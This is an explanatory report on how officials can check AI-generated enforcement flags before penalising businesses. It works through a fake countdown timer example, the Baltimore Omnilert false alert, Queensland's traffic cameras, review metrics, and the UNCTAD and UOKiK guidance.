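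Much of the research behind the pessimistic view also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a reviewer can't look up. A reviewer can, however, check a screenshot to see whether a box was pre-ticked. Green's first claim is therefore weaker for flags about visible facts than for flags that depend on a legal standard. People in the emissions experiment caught around four in five errors in the factual flags and fewer than one in three in the legal ones.

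Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the justification. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reaches a similar view from the Joint Research Centre's experiment and recommends an integrated system of technical measures, training and continuous monitoring instead of relying on individual overseers.

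Green's test could protect a worse status quo. Officials who work without software also make mistakes, and the meta-analyses found that people with AI usually do better than people alone. An authority that has to prove its new process is reliable, but never had to prove this about the old one, might keep the old one for that reason alone. Testing both on the same cases would be fairer.

The standard of proof also has to be high enough. Suppose an authority gives its reviewers 100 flags that it knows to be false, and they reject 80. With a sample that size, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If they reviewed the list of 372 correct and 570 wrong flags at that rate, and also rejected 10% of the correct ones, between 18% and 33% of the resulting fines would be mistaken. To bring this below 10%, they would have to catch about 93.5% of the wrong flags, which is more than people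 caught in the emissions experiment for even the easiest type of error.

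## Review practices that prevent unjustified penalties

If the authority divides the check into separate questions and provides the evidence to answer each one, reviewers are more likely to catch a wrong flag. No study seems to have tested a complete procedure of this kind for websites. The eight steps below are based on the work that Rossi and Parkin's interviewees described and the errors that researchers have found in detectors.

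| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence record | Flags without usable evidence | Wrong readings of good evidence |
| 2. Reproduce the finding on a fresh visit | One-off faults and effects of the software's own browser | Errors that the new visit repeats |
| 3. Check each factual claim against the record | Hallucinations, misquotations and wrong prices | Relevant facts that the software never recorded |
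| 4. Look for innocent explanations | Honest designs that resemble dark patterns | Explanations that nobody thinks of |
| 5. Seek facts the page cannot show | True claims that look false | False or incomplete business records |
| 6. Make the legal assessment separately | Accurately described designs that are lawful | Factual errors left over from earlier steps |
| 7. Put the case to the business | Mistakes that only the business can recognise | Mistakes about businesses that don't reply or prefer to pay |
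| 8. Decide with written reasons | Gaps between the evidence and the conclusion | Errors that everyone involved has accepted |

### One countdown timer from flag to decision

Suppose software visits an outdoor shop's website, where a rucksack costs €60 instead of €90 and a clock beside the price counts down from 15 minutes. According to the automated report, the clock restarted at 15 minutes after reaching zero, the price stayed at €60, and the page promised the offer would "never be repeated". The report lists the clock as a fake countdown timer.

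#### Preserve the evidence record

Rossi and Parkin's interviewees keep time-stamped screenshots and recordings, and some record continuously when they investigate a timer. The recording of the rucksack page has to continue past zero long enough to show the new clock and the price beside it. If it stops ten seconds early, it can't support the claim that the clock restarted, even if the software reports high confidence.

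Sun and colleagues' reviewers, who checked data brokers by hand, took full-page screenshots at every stage and recorded the whole session so that a colleague could follow the same route. An authority should also save the page code, the browser's cookies (small files that a site stores on a visitor's device), and the software's version and prompt. It can calculate a hash of each file to show later that nobody altered it. It should do all this before anyone contacts the shop, which may then change the page.

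#### Reproduce the finding on a fresh visit

An official now opens the page in an ordinary browser. Some businesses block visits from government addresses, so investigators use services that hide where they are connecting from.

An official checking this timer has to visit the page, then return in the same browser after the clock has run out. Some timers store their starting time in a cookie, so each new visitor gets 15 minutes and a returning visitor finds the full price. If the software deleted its cookies when it reloaded the page, it caused the restart itself, and an official who visits with a clean browser would repeat the mistake. If the clock is back at 15 minutes on the return visit and the price is still €60, the restart was real.

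Even if the clock had disappeared by then, the flag could still be right, because the recording would show what the page looked like earlier.

#### Check each factual claim against the record

The official checks each of the four statements against the evidence record. Three are correct. The words "never be repeated" do not appear in the screenshots or the page code, so the official deletes that claim and logs the deletion.

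This hallucination does not clear the shop, but it would have made its conduct look worse and might have increased a fine. It would also have given the shop an easy way to challenge the rest of the case. Rossi and Parkin's interviewees mentioned removing incorrect results as one way to make a tool more trustworthy.

#### Look for innocent explanations

The official writes down at least one lawful explanation and the evidence that would confirm it. The timer might count down to the deadline for next-day delivery and have nothing to do with the price. The shop might have extended a sale at the last minute, or the timer might be faulty.

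An official can settle the delivery question with a full-page screenshot, because any text about delivery should be near the clock. The clock is under the words "€60 offer", so the official rules out delivery. The official can't settle the other two questions from the page. Looking for alternative explanations is a sensible defence against the confirmation bias that affected West Midlands Police, but there is no direct evidence of how many wrong flags it would remove in web enforcement.

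#### Seek facts the page cannot show

The authority asks the shop for only the rucksack's price history and the timer's settings, which take less time to provide than all its sales records. Authorities can also question staff, visit the premises or consult experts, but these steps would be excessive for one rucksack.

Suppose the records show that the price has been €60 every day for four months and that the timer restarts automatically. That rules out both a last-minute extension and a fault. The timer came from an outside supplier. Rossi and Parkin note that smaller businesses may use dark patterns from such suppliers without realising it.

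#### Make the legal assessment separately

The label "fake countdown timer" already contains a conclusion, so whoever makes the legal assessment should start from the verified facts. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush customers into a decision. The assessor has to decide whether the timer amounted to such a statement, whether it was false, and whether it was meant to rush customers.

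In a small authority, the same official may have to do both jobs. A separate form would still help, because it would show whether the official answered the factual questions before considering the law.

#### Put the case to the business

The authority sends the shop the recording, the dates and the provision it may have broken, and gives it time to reply. Many authorities also give the shop a chance to fix the problem. Some avoid suggesting a specific fix because they don't want to endorse another design that may turn out to be unlawful.

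The shop replies that it installed the timer with its default settings, and removes the timer. If the shop had not replied, the authority should not have treated its silence as an admission. Some people may not answer because they never saw the questions, as the lawsuit over Michigan's fraud software alleged.

#### Decide with written reasons

The official finds a breach but issues a warning instead of a fine, because the shop is small, did not choose the setting deliberately and has removed the timer. In the written reasons, the official links each fact to a file in the evidence record, responds to the shop's explanation and gives their own name. Another official should be able to follow the reasons without opening the automated report.

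### A cleared flag must also stop the action

If the official had cleared the shop, everyone who could still act on the flag would have needed to know, such as a colleague with a draft penalty letter. An incident at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows what can happen when they aren't told.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025 it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

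| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

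Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet. The safety team had cancelled the alert at least 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the police arrived.

People had reviewed the image twice. Omnilert's staff thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system, whose safety team corrected the mistake. The correction came in time but did not reach the person who called for help.

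Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, including ten from the police department.

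The software may not have mistaken the packet itself for a gun. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the packet's colours and the way Allen held it. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand.

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director says the district has had no false positives, so its approach hasn't been tested in a case like Allen's.

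Training helps staff remember to check whether a flag has been cancelled, but a consumer authority can automate the check. It can keep a single status for each flag and set its letter-writing software to block all letters once a reviewer has cleared the case. If a letter has already gone out, someone has to withdraw it.

### Safeguards for the reviewer's judgement

The authority can have officials examine the evidence before they see the AI's flag. If the AI flags a fake countdown timer, for example, the official would first watch the recording and save an answer about what happened when the timer reached zero. An official who sees the flag first may simply agree with it. The best support for this practice is an experiment in which radiologists did much worse when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion, though it did not test whether delaying the suggestion helps.

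Delaying the flag doesn't hide everything, because officials know that the software sends them only suspicious pages. The authority can remove this clue by mixing in randomly chosen pages that the software did not flag. These also show what the software misses. If officials check a random sample of *n* unflagged pages and find no breaches, they can be 95% confident that the share with a breach is below about:

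3 ÷ *n*

With 300 unflagged pages checked, the upper limit on the rate of missed breaches is 1%, so a sweep that left 9,000 shops unflagged could still have missed up to 90 breaches. Checking unflagged pages does not directly prevent a mistaken fine, but without it an authority could make its software look more accurate by setting it to flag only the most obvious cases.

A second reviewer helps most when the two judgements are independent and the evidence is complete, as the earlier calculation showed. The second official should therefore see the evidence record but not the first official's conclusion. If they disagree, a third person should look at the recording instead of siding with the more senior official. The Baltimore case shows that a second group can correct the first, but one case does not show how often this happens.

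Reviewers also need an "uncertain" option. In Kocyigit and colleagues' test, three experts judged each screenshot and disagreed on more than a quarter of them. Reviewers cannot record such doubts on a form that offers only "breach" and "no breach". An official who chooses "uncertain" should state why, so that a recording that stops too early goes back to the investigator and a disputed legal point goes to a lawyer. If nobody can resolve the doubt, the authority should not impose a penalty. Officials could use the option to avoid difficult decisions, and there is no direct evidence that it reduces mistaken fines.

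The form should require about the same effort for every answer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to supply the right figure when they rejected a wrong one let more errors through. An official who must write a paragraph to reject a flag but can approve it with a click may also let more errors through.

A workload limit should depend on the type of flag. If checking a timer takes 45 minutes and an official has six hours a day for casework, the limit is eight timer flags a day. If the software produces 40, the authority can add staff, raise the threshold for flagging or decide not to pursue some flags, but it should not shorten each check to nine minutes. The evidence that overloaded reviewers stop intervening effectively comes from other kinds of decision, and there seems to be no study of how many website flags a person can check before accuracy falls.

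An authority can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting flags it knows to be false and counting how many they reject. Draft One's setting for inserting obvious mistakes is a simpler version, but an officer can remove an absurd sentence and still overlook a subtler error. Planted flags for websites should therefore resemble the software's real mistakes, such as mistaking a delivery clock for an offer timer. The system also has to block any letter based on a planted flag, or the test could cause an unjustified penalty.

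### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Queensland, in Australia, uses several layers of review for traffic fines. Cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software looks for drivers holding phones and people without a properly worn seatbelt. Staff at the private company that runs the system check the photos it flags. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review every remaining case before the state issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024:

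| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Assessments reviewed by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued, including ones later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The company's staff forwarded only about one in 20 of the assessments they reviewed. The software is meant to discard photos that are unlikely to show an offence, so this low rate does not mean it is badly designed. The auditors explain that the large number of human reviews lets staff check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. Such low precision is acceptable only because people check the photos before anyone is fined.

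The revenue office's figures are the best evidence here for a further review. Its staff issued no fine in about 23,000 of the 137,000 cases, or one in six, even though the company's staff had already approved these cases. Without that review, up to 23,000 more people might have received fines, though some of them may have committed an offence that the photo did not prove.

The figures don't show how often the two revenue office reviewers disagreed, whether they judged the photos separately, or how many fines the state later withdrew or lost in court. They also don't show how many offences the software missed in the 205.7 million assessments that the company's staff did not review. If 0.1% of those showed an offence, the software missed about 206,000, which is more than the number of fines. The transport department audits the software every week to verify that its results match human assessments,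 but the auditors do not report what those audits found.

The Queensland Audit Office judged that the department had put useful controls in place but had not fully assessed the system's ethical risks. It told the department to check whether its controls were complete and effective.

Checking a photo is also much quicker than checking a timer. If the company's staff spent ten seconds on each assessment, the 2.7 million reviews would take 7,500 hours a year, roughly the work of four or five people. At 45 minutes each, the same reviews would take about two million hours. A consumer authority can use Queensland's layers of review only if its software flags far fewer cases or its officials check only the flags they plan to act on.

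### What to measure

The overturn rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers reject, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose two authorities each review 1,000 flags and reject 40:

| | Authority A | Authority B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags before review | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 80% | 10% |
| Flags approved | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong flags among those approved | 10 (1%) | 360 (38%) |

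Both have an overturn rate of 4%. Authority A has good software and attentive reviewers, while Authority B has bad software and reviewers who approve almost everything. Planted errors can tell them apart. If reviewers never reject correct flags, the share of flags that were wrong before review is:

overturn rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

For Authority A this is 5% (4% ÷ 80%), and for Authority B it is 40% (4% ÷ 10%). If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, both authorities will look better than they are.

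A sudden change in the overturn rate deserves attention in either direction. A fall from 20% to 4% after a software update could mean that the new version is more accurate, or that its more convincing explanations have made reviewers less careful. The authority can find out which by having people review a sample of the flags without seeing the explanations.

Errors found on appeal show which mistakes every earlier check missed. The authority should count the fines it withdrew after a complaint as well as those a court cancelled, and record the reason for each. Because many businesses pay or settle instead of appealing, it should also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged penalties.

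Time per case can reveal nominal review, but an average can hide it. If half the cases take 30 seconds and the other half take 40 minutes, the average is about 20 minutes, which looks reasonable. A more useful measure is the number of approvals made in less time than it takes to open the recording and find the moment when the clock reached zero. The system can also log whether the reviewer opened the recording. Requiring a minimum time would achieve little by itself, because officials could leave the page open while doing something else.

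Differences between reviewers are easiest to interpret when the authority assigns flags at random. Suppose officials review 200 flags each and reject an average of 24, or 12%. If they differed only by chance, nearly all of them should reject between about 15 and 33. Someone who rejects four is probably using a different standard or not looking properly. Someone who rejects 60 may be too lenient, or may be the only one who has noticed a fault in the software. Giving several officials the same cases and comparing their reasons would help distinguish these possibilities.

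### Correcting past cases

One successful appeal can reveal an error that affects many businesses. Suppose a shop proves that its genuine timer restarted only because the software deleted its own cookies. The authority has already fined 60 shops over timers, and the same fault could have affected any whose timer relies on cookies.

The authority should first suspend open cases that depend on the same finding. The software's version history shows when the fault began, and the saved page code shows which timers used cookies. If 22 of the 60 did, officials can re-examine only those 22 cases. If the authority had saved only screenshots, it would have to reopen all 60, and many of the shops would have changed their websites by then.

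The new review has to use a method that can reveal the error. Rereading the automated reports would confirm the same false restarts, just as checking the division in a Robodebt case would have confirmed a false debt. Officials need to look for recordings in which the software kept its cookies, or ask the shops for the timer's settings. If neither exists, the authority can no longer prove the breach and should cancel the fine, much as Michigan did with findings based on averaged wages.

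The review should also include shops that paid, settled or lost an appeal. Michigan left out cases that had already gone through appeals, but an appeal decided without considering the cookie problem doesn't show that the fine was correct. The authority should contact the affected shops itself, return their money and correct any public announcement that named them. Otherwise each successful appeal corrects only one case, as happened under Robodebt.

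Once the authority has fixed the software, it can test the new version on the 22 saved cases before using it again. It can also use those cases as a source of realistic planted errors.

### The UNCTAD checklist and UOKiK's guidelines

Consumer authorities have little official guidance on these practices. UNCTAD's *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence* comes from a working group at the UN's trade and development body. UOKiK and El Salvador's consumer agency drafted it. Ten of its 15 items cover choosing a suitable task, confirming that AI is the right tool, setting goals, developing the system in stages, fitting it into existing systems, funding, data quality, privacy, security and the environment. The other five bear more directly on review:

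| Item | Advice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Build and train the right team | Practise on mock cases and appoint someone who can explain technical matters to lawyers | Which errors staff must be able to catch before they review real cases |
| 9. Monitor and refine the system | Track measures such as accuracy, speed and user satisfaction, and review the tool every three months | How to measure accuracy, what error rate is acceptable, and how well the reviewers perform |
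| 10. Be transparent about AI use | Document decisions so that others can audit them | Which evidence to keep, and for how long |
| 11. Comply with ethical standards and the law | Involve legal experts and make sure the system makes no unchecked decisions | What counts as a check |
| 14. Maintain decisional authority | Have a qualified legal officer review and approve AI recommendations on enforcement | What evidence the officer must examine, and how much time the officer needs |

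UNCTAD describes the checklist as non-prescriptive, so some of these gaps are deliberate. Agencies differ too much in size and legal powers for one time limit or error rate to suit them all. But an agency could follow item 14 just by having a lawyer read and sign the AI's summary, and a lawyer may not notice that the software deleted its cookies. The checklist mentions due process but gives no procedure for hearing from the business, stopping action once a flag is cleared, or correcting past cases.

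User satisfaction is a risky measure to include, because officials may like a tool that makes flags easy to approve. Speed is a risky measure too. In El Salvador, staff built a tool that supplies standard text for decisions, after concluding that full AI was too expensive and not the most practical solution. Cases that used to take six to eight months now take about two. The agency limited the tool to violations that don't require assessing intent and for which the evidence is generally indisputable, and legal staff complete and validate each text. These are sensible ways to limit mistakes, but UNCTAD gives no error rates from before or after the change.

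The checklist's other examples also do not show how many errors reviewers caught. Thailand's consumer agency requires qualified staff to review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. South Korea's agency encountered hallucinations and responded with better data and feedback from staff, but heavy workloads made it hard to involve experts in early tests.

UOKiK has committed to having people review all AI results and qualified case officers make the final decisions, but it has not publicly specified what a case officer must open, check or write down before approving a flag. It may eventually provide more detail. It told UNCTAD that its dark-pattern project would run until April 2026, and in March it was still preparing guidelines on using AI in its work. It does not appear to have published them since.
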